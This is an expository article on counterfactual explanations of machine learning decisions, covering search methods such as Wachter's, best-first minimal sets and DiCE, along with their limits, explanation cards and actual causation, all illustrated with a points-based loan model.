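# Counterfactual explanations of machine learning decisions and their limits

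## What a counterfactual explanation is and how one is computed

A counterfactual explanation of a machine learning decision states how the model's input would have had to differ for the decision to come out differently. In the standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 a year is refused a loan and told that the lender would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the best-known early statement of the idea. Counterfactuals can also explain other decisions that models make or inform, such as those on bail, university admission and the screening of job applicants. Researchers disagree about how much a counterfactual explanation tells the person who receives it. It can leave out factors that also drove the decision and give a false impression of which factors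 mattered most.

### Features, scores and decisions

A model takes in a list of features, which are facts about a case such as income or postcode, and computes a number called the score. The decision comes from comparing the score with a threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, warn against confusing the score with the decision. A lender may well grant credit to someone with a fairly high estimated probability of default if the interest rate is high enough, so explaining the estimate is not enough to explain the decision.

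Explanations can also be global, describing the model as a whole, or local, dealing with one output. Counterfactual explanations are local, which has a practical advantage for large models. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) studied models with a vocabulary of 73,730 words that flag web pages as adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. A single decision tree built to imitate one model had 327 nodes and still agreed with it only 87% of the time. It took more than 2,000 of the most heavily weighted words to account for even half of the individual classifications. Yet the explanation for any one page was usually about a dozen words long.

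A much smaller model is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose a lender adds up an applicant's adverse points and denies the loan if the total is 5 or more.

| Feature | Adverse points |
|---|---|
| Low income | 4 |
| Short credit history | 3 |
| High card balance | 2 |
| Postcode | 1 |

One applicant has all four marks, scores 10 and is denied a loan. Without the income and card balance marks, the applicant would score 4 and the lender would grant the loan. "With a higher income and a lower card balance, you would have got the loan" is therefore a correct counterfactual explanation. It is one of several, and which one the applicant receives depends on how the method searches.

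### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter and colleagues treat the task as a search for the input that lies closest to the real one and gets a different result. To train a model, a developer holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit. Here the roles are reversed: the weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts the input. It looks for an input $x'$ that solves

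$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

In this formula, $x$ is the applicant's real input, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the altered input, and $y'$ is the target score. The first term, the squared gap between the score and the target, pushes the altered input towards the other outcome. The second term, $d(x,x')$, is the distance between the altered input and the real one, and it keeps the two close. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the search solves the problem for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

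The loan example shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. Suppose the target is 4 points, the highest score that still gets a loan, and the distance is the number of marks cleared.

| Marks cleared | Points left | Decision | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Denied | 3.6 | 36 |
| Income | 6 | Denied | 1.4 | 5 |
| Income, credit history | 3 | Granted | 2.1 | 3 |
| Income, card balance | 4 | Granted | 2.0 | 2 |

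At 0.1, clearing income alone has the lowest loss, but the applicant would still be turned down, so this is not a counterfactual. At 1, the target has enough weight that clearing both income and card balance has the lowest loss.

With real data the distance needs more thought, because features come in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

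which adds up the change in each feature $k$ after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. If half of all applicants have an income within £10,000 of the median, the deviation is £10,000 and a rise of £5,000 counts as 0.5. A change is cheap where people vary a lot anyway. Adding up absolute differences (the $L_1$ distance) also tends to leave most features exactly as they were, whereas squared differences favour small changes to everything.

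Their own trial shows how much the choice of distance affects the result. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring five students' predictions to the average. With plain squared distance, and with race held to one of the two values the data allow, the counterfactuals included impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The search changed the grade average because its numerical range is much smaller than that of the exam scores, so changes that were large for a grade average added little to the distance. With the weighted $L_1$ distance, the grade average stayed the same for all five students, and the counterfactuals changed only the exam score and, for the two Black students, race.

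### Searching for an irreducible set of features

The other standard method finds a set of features that the decision jointly depended on. To change a feature, the search sets it to a reference value chosen in advance, such as the population average, instead of looking for the best value. Martens and Provost introduced the approach for documents, where changing a feature means deleting a word. In one of their examples, the classifier stopped labeling a web page as adult content once they deleted six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Those two words may be on the list because adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

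Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the definition to features of any kind. Write $C(I)$ for the system's decision on a case $I$, and $I'(E)$ for the same case after every feature in the set $E$ has moved to its reference value. If the actual decision was $c$, then $E$ explains it when two conditions hold:

$$C(I'(E))\neq c$$

$$C(I'(E'))=c \quad\text{for every } E'\subset E$$

A set is causal if changing all of it flips the decision, and irreducible if changing any smaller part of it alone does not flip the decision. A set that meets both conditions is a minimal counterfactual set.

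In the loan example, the reference value of each feature is the absence of the mark. Income and card balance together meet both conditions, since clearing both leaves 4 points, while clearing only income leaves 6 and clearing only card balance leaves 8. Adding the postcode would break the second condition, because income and card balance already flip the decision without it. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible, because a set of three features can be irreducible even where a set of two also exists.

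A brute-force search for such sets would try every single feature, then every pair, then every triple. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this is feasible only for the shortest documents. Martens and Provost instead use a best-first search, which always continues from the partial set that has moved the score furthest towards a different decision. The generalised version by Fernández-Loría and colleagues works as follows on the loan example.

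1. The search starts from the unchanged application, at 10 points, and tries each feature separately. Clearing income leaves 6 points, credit history 7, card balance 8 and postcode 9.
2. Income has the lowest remaining score but still leads to a denial, so the search extends it by one feature at a time. Income with credit history leaves 3 points, with card balance 4, with postcode 5.
3. Income with credit history now has the lowest score, and the decision flips. The search checks all smaller parts of the pair, finds that none of them flips the decision, and records the pair as an explanation.
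4. Income with card balance comes next, at 4 points. It passes the same checks, and the search records it too.
5. From here on the search skips every set that contains an explanation it has already recorded, because such a set cannot be irreducible.

Further rounds find one more set, and the search stops when no candidates remain or when it reaches a limit, by default 30 rounds. In exchange for speed, the method may miss some explanations, including the shortest. For linear models, however, which add up a separate contribution from each feature, as the loan example does, Martens and Provost proved that the first explanation found is always one of the smallest. The search removes the largest contributions first, so no smaller set of features could lower the score by as much.

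The two methods give different explanations of this applicant's denial, and both are true. The nearest-input search, with a target of 4 points, returns income and card balance, because clearing income and credit history lowers the score a point past the target and the squared gap penalises that. That larger drop in score is also why the best-first search reports income and credit history first.

The people running the search can also steer it by assigning a cost to each feature, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues let them do. The search then looks for the largest change in score per unit of cost. In their example, a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. It may be true that the system would not have warned a woman with the same record, but he can't act on that. Giving sex an infinite cost keeps it out of every explanation and directs the search to his daily habits.

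### Returning several counterfactuals at once

If there are several correct counterfactuals, one remedy is to give the applicant more than one. Running the nearest-input search repeatedly from random starting points may do this, but the runs often end in the same place. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method, DiCE, that searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together and rewards them for differing from one another. It minimises

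$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

As in the earlier formula, the first two terms favour counterfactuals that reach the other outcome and stay near the real input. But DiCE replaces the squared gap, which penalises any distance from the target score, with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold. An applicant only needs to pass the threshold and gains nothing from reaching a particular score beyond it.

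The third term is new. $K$ is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

$$K_{i,j}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

Two identical counterfactuals have distance 0 and an entry of 1, and the entry shrinks as they move apart. For two counterfactuals with entry $s$ between them, the determinant is $1-s^2$, so duplicates score 0. In the loan example, one counterfactual changes income and credit history, and the other changes income and card balance. The altered applications differ in two of four features, which is a distance of 0.5 by DiCE's measure for categories, so $s$ is 2/3 and the determinant is about 0.56. Because the formula subtracts this term, the search favors counterfactuals that are further apart.

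Making counterfactuals more varied tends to put them further from the real input, since they cannot all be the nearest one. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1 after trying a range of values. On 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering income, two kinds of credit decision and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals flipped the model's decision, however many it generated per case. On one of the loan datasets, with ten counterfactuals per case, the numerical features varied up to eleven times as much as under the simpler methods, but the counterfactuals also lay further from the real input. A clean-up step then undoes small changes to numerical features for as long as the decision stays flipped, which shortens the explanation.

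Dozens of other methods now exist, and many also require the altered input to be plausible, meaning that it resembles cases that actually occur. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best overall. Wachter and colleagues' method was among those that stayed closest to the original input, but the altered inputs it produced could be unlike anything in the data. DiCE was among those that changed the fewest features.

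### Why the form became popular

Counterfactual explanations are appealing largely because nobody has to understand the model to use them. Wachter and colleagues wrote during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and they pointed out that a modern network may have more than ten million parameters. No lay reader can follow a model that large. A counterfactual describes only how the output depends on the input, which also lets a company keep its model secret.

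Computing a counterfactual explanation can require access to the model that reading one does not. The search in the 2017 paper uses gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in each feature, so it requires a differentiable model such as a neural network. For models without gradients, such as those built from decision trees, developers commonly use evolutionary search, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), which adds that existing methods usually cannot guarantee the best answer. The best-first search needs only the model's scores. An even simpler approach is to search the training data for the most similar case that received a different decision. NICE, a method described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), starts from that case and copies its values into the applicant's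 record until the decision flips. It works for any classifier. But methods that only query the model may need very many queries, which Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, note is expensive, and impractical for anyone with limited access.

Counterfactual explanations are also attractive because they can be short, but their length depends heavily on the method. For a model that scores diabetes risk from eight features, Wachter and colleagues (2017) produced explanations that changed only one or two features, such as insulin level. But when Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with between 7 and 60 features, Wachter and colleagues' method changed a median of 16 features for tree-based models and 15 for neural networks. DiCE changed a median of 2. Their own method changed a median of 1, using a logical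 solver to prove that changing only some of the selected features could not flip the prediction, whatever values they took. So searching for few changed features, rather than a small distance from the original input, usually finds a very short counterfactual. However, the single feature may have to change a lot, because the solver does not limit the size of the change.

Finally, a counterfactual can guide action. Wachter and colleagues say a person may want an explanation in order to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change before trying again. "Poor credit history" is little help with the last of these, but a concrete alternative profile might be. The person has to be able to reach that profile, and the basic formulas don't ensure this. When Mothilal and colleagues used DiCE to find changes that would move an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education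 into the higher income class, one result was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. DiCE therefore lets users fix features that cannot change and set ranges for the rest, such as a ceiling on income. Someone has to supply those limits because the model has no information about what an applicant can do.

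## What a counterfactual establishes about one decision

A correct counterfactual explanation shows that a specific change to the input would have changed the decision. In the loan example, the application would have been approved if the income and card balance had met their thresholds. Everything else in the application stayed the same, so those two changes together made the difference. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the altered application.

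Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that an altered input shows only that its changes are sufficient to flip the decision, not that each one was needed, unless the search found the closest such input. Suppose a woman would get a loan with a higher salary, and the explanation she receives describes a man with that higher salary. The explanation is correct, but she would conclude that her gender counted against her even if it has no effect on the model. A minimal set of changes would leave out gender, because the higher salary alone flips the decision.

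### A fact about the model

A counterfactual explanation describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. In *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) gives the example of a patient whom a model rates as likely to have a stroke. The model would have predicted a low risk if the patient's body mass index had been 27 instead of 33. This can be true even if the model has only learned a correlation and losing weight would not lower this patient's risk. Similarly, a change can get a loan applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. Freiesleben calls this gaming the predictor, as opposed to improving one's qualification.

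Counterfactual explanations also differ from adversarial examples in their relation to the world. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, such as the well-known 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. The same search for a nearby input with a different output can produce either one, and Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) also regard the two as formally equivalent. They think the difference is that people can understand a change in income but not a change in scattered pixels.

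Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example must be an input the model gets wrong. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. In his loan case, "with a higher salary and one loan fewer, you would have been accepted" is a counterfactual explanation, while falsely claiming to own two more pets to get the loan is an attack. Although the definitions differ, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. A search for an explanation can therefore return an adversarial example, and telling them apart requires knowing the correct answer for the altered input.

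### What an applicant is likely to assume

People usually want to know more than the outcome for one altered input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

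The explanation concerns a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. By the time she has the money the explanation calls for, she will be older and earning more, so it doesn't cover her new application. To rely on the advice, she has to assume that a higher income or balance will not hurt her (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold after other changes, such as ageing two years (stability of the counterfactual). She may also assume that similar applicants would get similar advice (stability around the input).

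All three assumptions have formal definitions. Write $x_0$ for her real input, $x_C$ for the counterfactual and $f$ for the score. Unlike in the points example, a higher score is better here, and the bank grants the loan if the score is at least $t$. The counterfactual is monotone in feature $j$ if

$$f(x_C+\lambda e_j)\ge t \quad\text{for every } \lambda\ge 0$$

where $e_j$ is an increase of one unit in that feature alone. The counterfactual is stable if there are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ for the features, with $l<x_C<u$, such that

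$$f(x)\ge t \quad\text{for every } l<x<u$$

The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and every application inside it succeeds. For stability around the input, the box surrounds the real application instead, so $l<x_0<u$, and

$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr) \quad\text{for every } l<x<u$$

The bank currently refuses everyone in this box, and all of them would get the loan by making the same change.

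The lender in the points example is well behaved in all these respects. Once the income and card balance marks are gone, at most 4 points can remain, whatever the rest of the application looks like. But a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, can have a jagged boundary between approvals and refusals, with notches and islands. Suppose the $14,000 balance lies on an island of approvals that covers only balances from $13,900 to $14,100 and ages from 31 to 33. The explanation is still correct, but each assumption fails:

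- **Monotonicity:** With $15,000, she has saved too much and the model refuses her.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** With exactly $14,000 at the age of 34, she is too old for the island.
- **Stability around the input:** A similar applicant who starts with $4,500 and adds $10,000 ends up at $14,500, which is also off the island.

Even this counterfactual is technically stable, because the definition requires only some box, however small. The size of the box is what matters to the applicant.

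Günther and colleagues give an example of this kind of boundary. They trained a forest of 20 trees on Californian census data to predict whether people have a high income. For the person in their example, working longer hours than the counterfactual suggested turned the prediction back to low. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) provides some evidence on a related problem, errors in the applicant's record. It tested counterfactuals computed from records with missing values. With one value missing, the median validity of the advice was 0.713 for ordinary methods and 0.856 for methods designed to be robust, where 1 means the advice always worked. With three values missing, the figures fell to 0.589 and 0.703.

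### When an explanation is informative

The applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the bank's model has a smooth boundary or a jagged one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about this problem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models consistent with what the recipient already knows, for instance that the bank uses a decision tree. Learning the score for $x_0$ narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give $x_0$ that score. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which the explanation is also valid.

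Ruling out a few models is not enough, since almost any explanation does that. The remaining models must also be more limited in how they can treat other cases. To test this, draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases and list every pattern of outputs that the models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

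Here $|_S$ restricts the models to their outputs on the sample. In other words, the explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern that was possible before.

The theorem for counterfactuals distinguishes weak counterfactuals from strong ones. A weak counterfactual is any input that receives the other decision, while a strong one is guaranteed to be the closest such input to the original.

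| Counterfactual | What the recipient knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It is a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | No |
| Weak | It is a tree with a known maximum depth | Yes |
| Weak, reported with its score | Its score can change only at a limited rate | Yes |
| Strong | It is a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | Yes |

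The first result holds because these classes are flexible enough that, for any pattern of outputs on the sample, some model in the class produces that pattern while refusing the applicant and approving the counterfactual input. The applicant therefore cannot rule out any pattern. A tree of depth $K$ is less flexible because it can divide the inputs into at most $2^K$ regions, and accommodating the counterfactual can use up one of them.

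If the score can change only at a limited rate, a counterfactual can also show that nearby inputs would succeed. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0, and the score can change by at most 0.1 for every $1,000 in the account. If the counterfactual has a score of 0.2, then every balance within $2,000 of it also succeeds, as long as the other features stay the same. The applicant needs to know the counterfactual's score to work out this margin, which could be almost zero if the counterfactual barely passes.

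A strong counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to the applicant's own gets the same refusal. This is of limited use to someone who wants a loan, because she learns where she would still be refused but not what happens beyond the counterfactual. Most search methods also cannot guarantee that they have found the closest approved input. Finding the smallest change to any single feature is not enough either, since other cases almost never differ from hers in only one feature.

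Giving the applicant several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, does not change the negative result. Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of weak counterfactuals is still uninformative for the flexible classes. The result holds even when the provider is honest and the explanation is computed correctly. Günther and colleagues also proved similar results for SHAP and other methods.

The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, so the chance that another case exactly matches the counterfactual is zero. But the points example has only 16 possible applications, so learning the outcome of one rules something out.

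More importantly, the theorem is limited to what the recipient can conclude with certainty. An applicant who thinks banks rarely use erratic models can reasonably expect $15,000 to work too. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. Their result still shows that her confidence depends on her beliefs about banks, because the explanation alone does not support it. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They also regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, since an informative explanation can still be of no practical help.

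### The missing equation

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, reach a similar conclusion using James Woodward's theory of causal explanation from the philosophy of science. On this theory, an explanation needs a generalisation, such as an equation, that relates the causes to the outcome and correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed the causes. It also needs particular cases that show how the outcome would have differed.

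A generalisation alone is not enough to explain a case. In a standard example, every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones takes them, but this doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that counterfactual explanations have the opposite fault, because they supply the cases without the generalisation.

In one example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and is denied a loan that he would have got if he earned $35,000. Perhaps a change in pay has no effect on the model's output until his salary reaches exactly $35,000. Or perhaps $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is consistent with both, so it doesn't show how much each feature matters, how the score changes with salary or how the features interact.

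In the points example, the equation is the sum of the adverse points. Anyone who has the equation and the threshold can work out every counterfactual, including those the lender did not mention.

Most models have no equation that short, so White and d'Avila Garcez try to approximate one around each case. They had introduced their method, CLEAR, a year earlier, in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2020). It works as follows:

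1. For each feature separately, CLEAR searches for the smallest change that flips the decision.
2. It generates 50,000 artificial cases and runs them through the model. It keeps about 200 that are close to the real case, choosing them so that they cover both sides of the decision boundary.
3. It fits an equation to these cases. The equation can include squares and products of features, and it must give the model's actual output for the real case.
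4. It uses the equation to estimate the changes from step 1. The gap between an estimate and the true change is the fidelity error.

In one example, a model gave a person a 0.69 probability of having diabetes. Glucose had to fall by 0.557 on the model's rescaled values to lower the probability to 0.5. The fall calculated from the equation was 0.512, an error of 0.045.

White and d'Avila Garcez compared CLEAR with LIME, which also fits a simple equation around a case but does not search for counterfactuals. The table shows how often the estimated change was within 0.25 of the true one. The middle column gives the results for CLEAR when it also used the decision-flipping inputs from step 1 to fit the equation.

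| Dataset | CLEAR | CLEAR, fitted with counterfactuals | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% | 80% | 26% |
| Iris flowers | 80% | 99.8% | 30% |
| Diabetes | 57% | 77% | 20% |
| Credit card default | 39% | 55% | 12% |
| Breast cancer | 54% | 81% | 14% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from 2020 and from small models. LIME was also not designed to estimate counterfactuals. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge this, but reply that the test is appropriate if Woodward is right about what an explanation needs. The middle column also somewhat overstates CLEAR's performance, because the equation was partly fitted to the same points used in the test.

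The remedy is hard to apply. Even in its best configuration, CLEAR missed almost half of the changes on the credit card data. In one experiment on the income data, the equations fit the nearby cases closely, with an average adjusted R² of 0.97, and classified 98% correctly, but only 59% of the estimated changes were within the limit. An equation can therefore seem accurate and still mislead an applicant about what would change the decision, so whoever provides it has to measure and report its errors.

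A more accurate equation may also be too complex for most people to read. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest giving the full equation to data scientists, while a bank customer might get a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals. But then the customer doesn't get the generalisation that was supposed to make the counterfactuals explanatory.

### Explanation cards

An explanation card, the proposal in Günther and colleagues' 2026 paper, keeps the counterfactual and adds a plain statement of how far it can be trusted. Their example uses a decision tree that they trained on German credit data. The model refuses a loan to an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put 100 German marks in it. The card adds the following information:

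- The advice remains valid as long as the applicant has savings above 100 marks and does not open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans do not affect the prediction.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
- The same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings.

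The addition matters because someone given only the counterfactual, without the warning about the checking account, might open both accounts on the same visit to the bank and unknowingly lose the guarantee.

A second card advises someone with a predicted low income to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice is guaranteed to hold if the person works longer hours, but not if they continue their education beyond a master's degree. People would probably assume that more education could only help.

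For a single decision tree, the provider can read these limits from the model. Each split on the path to the approval sets a limit on one feature, such as savings above a certain amount. Together, the limits form a box in which the model approves every application. To find similar applicants who could use the same advice, the provider shifts this box back by the suggested change and keeps the part where the model currently refuses people.

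Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of stability, either around itself or around the input, is informative even if the model could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it guarantees approval only along a single line of inputs, and the chance that another case lies exactly on that line is zero.

The provider has to analyse the model's behaviour around each case as well as find the counterfactual. Templates can automate the wording, but each combination of explanation method and use needs its own design. Finding the region is also harder for a large forest or neural network than for one tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes optimisation methods that compute whole regions of valid counterfactuals instead of single points. If the region is tiny, the provider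 has to state this on the card, and the applicant learns that the advice is nearly useless. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions from them.

The guarantee on a card also applies only to the current model. A lender may retrain its model before the applicant has time to act, as *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) notes. Several methods search for counterfactuals that remain valid after such changes, but the same paper finds that their published robustness scores are not comparable. It also warns that a robustness score can look better than it is unless readers know how far the counterfactuals are from the original inputs.

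Making a counterfactual robust to changes in the model often means moving it further from the original input. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a method that looks for inputs that many plausible versions of the model would approve. The more agreement the method requires, the further the counterfactual moves. If the bank wanted its advice to hold for the two years the applicant needs to save, it might have to ask her to save more than $14,000.

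## Factors left out when a decision has more than one cause

An explanation card can warn an applicant about how far a counterfactual holds, but it still describes only one way of reversing the decision. There are often several, involving different features. An applicant who is told that a higher income and a lower credit card balance would have secured the loan may conclude that the lender refused it only because of income and card balance. According to the omission objection, this conclusion can be wrong even though the explanation is true, because other features may also have counted towards the refusal.

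### Three explanations of one denial

The applicant in the loan example has 10 adverse points, and the lender grants loans to applicants with 4 or fewer. A successful change therefore has to remove at least 6 points. No single mark is worth that much, but some pairs of marks are.

| Marks cleared | Points cleared | Points left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, credit history | 7 | 3 | Granted |
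| Income, card balance | 6 | 4 | Granted |
| Income, postcode | 5 | 5 | Denied |
| Credit history, card balance | 5 | 5 | Denied |
| Credit history, postcode | 4 | 6 | Denied |
| Card balance, postcode | 3 | 7 | Denied |

The two successful pairs are minimal counterfactual sets, because no single mark flips the decision. A set of three marks can be minimal only if it contains neither pair. Any three marks that include income also include credit history or card balance, so they contain one of the pairs. The only other set of three is credit history, card balance and postcode. Together these clear exactly 6 points, and no two of them clear more than 5. The denial therefore has three minimal counterfactual sets:

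- income and credit history
- income and card balance
- credit history, card balance and postcode

Each set gives a correct explanation, but each leaves out at least one mark that appears in another. Postcode appears only in the longest set, so a lender that always gives the shortest explanation will never mention it. Giving both of the two-mark explanations would still leave it out.

This can matter to the applicant later. Suppose they cannot raise their income, but over a few years they build up a credit history and pay off the card. They now have 5 points, for income and postcode, and the lender refuses them again. An otherwise identical applicant in another postcode would have 4 points and get the loan. The original explanation was true, but it did not show that the postcode could decide the outcome.

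Postcode is a minor factor in this model. It changes the decision in only one of the eight combinations of the other three marks, the one where income is the only other mark. But even a minor factor can be important to disclose, for example if postcodes in the lender's area correlate closely with ethnicity.

### The but-for test

Whether the postcode contributed to the original denial depends on what counts as a cause. Under the usual legal test, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A (Halpern, 2015, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*). The idea goes back to Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known modern version in 1973 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*).

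None of the four marks passes this test, because clearing only one of them never flips the decision. Taken strictly, the test implies that none of the marks caused the denial, but together they must have, because the lender considered nothing else.

The loan denial is overdetermined because the marks against the applicant add up to more than the denial needed, so the application would still be denied if any one of them were removed. Philosophers have long debated similar cases. In preemption, one process cuts off another. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. In symmetrical overdetermination, neither process gets there first, as when several assassins shoot the same victim at once. The loan denial is of the symmetrical kind, since the model adds up all the marks.

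Lewis thought symmetrical cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other authors count these cases against the but-for test, and adds that no attempt to deal with preemption and overdetermination is entirely satisfactory.

### Actual causes

The most influential repair is in Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They test whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause, either in the actual situation or under some contingency, meaning a situation in which certain other things are different. For example, if two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest and either match alone would burn it down, the fire doesn't actually depend on the first match, but it would if the second arsonist had not dropped one. The same is true of the second match, so both are actual causes of the fire.

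Their full definition also covers chains of intermediate events. For a model with two-valued features that feed straight into the decision, it reduces to something simpler. As before, $C(I'(E))$ is the decision after every feature in the set $E$ has moved to its reference value. Feature $j$ is an actual cause of decision $c$ if there is a set $W$ of other features such that

$$C(I'(W\cup\{j\}))\neq c$$

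$$C(I'(W'))=c \quad\text{for every } W'\subseteq W$$

The set $W$ is the contingency. Changing $j$ and $W$ together must flip the decision, but changing only $W$, or any part of it, must not. A but-for cause is the special case where $W$ is empty. Every mark in the loan example meets the definition.

| Mark | Contingency | Points with the mark | Points without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Card balance cleared | 8 | 4 |
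| Credit history | Income cleared | 6 | 3 |
| Card balance | Income cleared | 6 | 4 |
| Postcode | Credit history and card balance cleared | 5 | 4 |

In models like this, a feature is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal counterfactual set. The other members of that set serve as the contingency. Conversely, suppose changing $j$ flips the decision under the contingency $W$. Then $W$ and $j$ together contain a minimal set, which must include $j$ because no part of $W$ flips the decision without it. An explanation that reports one minimal set therefore omits every actual cause outside it.

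Omission is also possible when one feature does pass the but-for test. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model with three features, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 when

$$0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ge 0.5$$

If all three features are 1, the sum is 0.6 and the output is 1.

| Set to 0 | Sum | Output |
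|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0 |

Only $x_1$ is a but-for cause on its own. But if $x_3$ is set to 0, the output depends on $x_2$, because the sum is 0.5 with it and 0.4 without it. The same holds with $x_2$ and $x_3$ swapped, so all three are actual causes. The minimal counterfactual sets are $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ together with $x_3$. The shortest explanation names $x_1$ and leaves out the other two, even though $x_1$ contributes only 0.4, which is not enough to produce the output by itself.

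Halpern tightened the definition in 2015 so that a contingency may hold other events as they actually were but may not change them. If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down the forest, neither is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause and each is part of it. Under this definition, the three minimal counterfactual sets in the loan example are the three causes of the denial. An applicant who is told about income and card balance learns one complete cause but not that there are two more.

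One reason for the change was that the older definition can count too many things as causes. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Under the older definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The 2015 definition doesn't settle whether the postcode is a cause only in this empty sense, as a defender of short explanations might think, because it counts both the antidote and the postcode as parts of a cause.

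Halpern and Hitchcock's refinement separates the two cases by considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoned coffee fails this condition, but an applicant with a longer credit history, a lower card balance and a different postcode is ordinary, so the postcode still counts as a cause.

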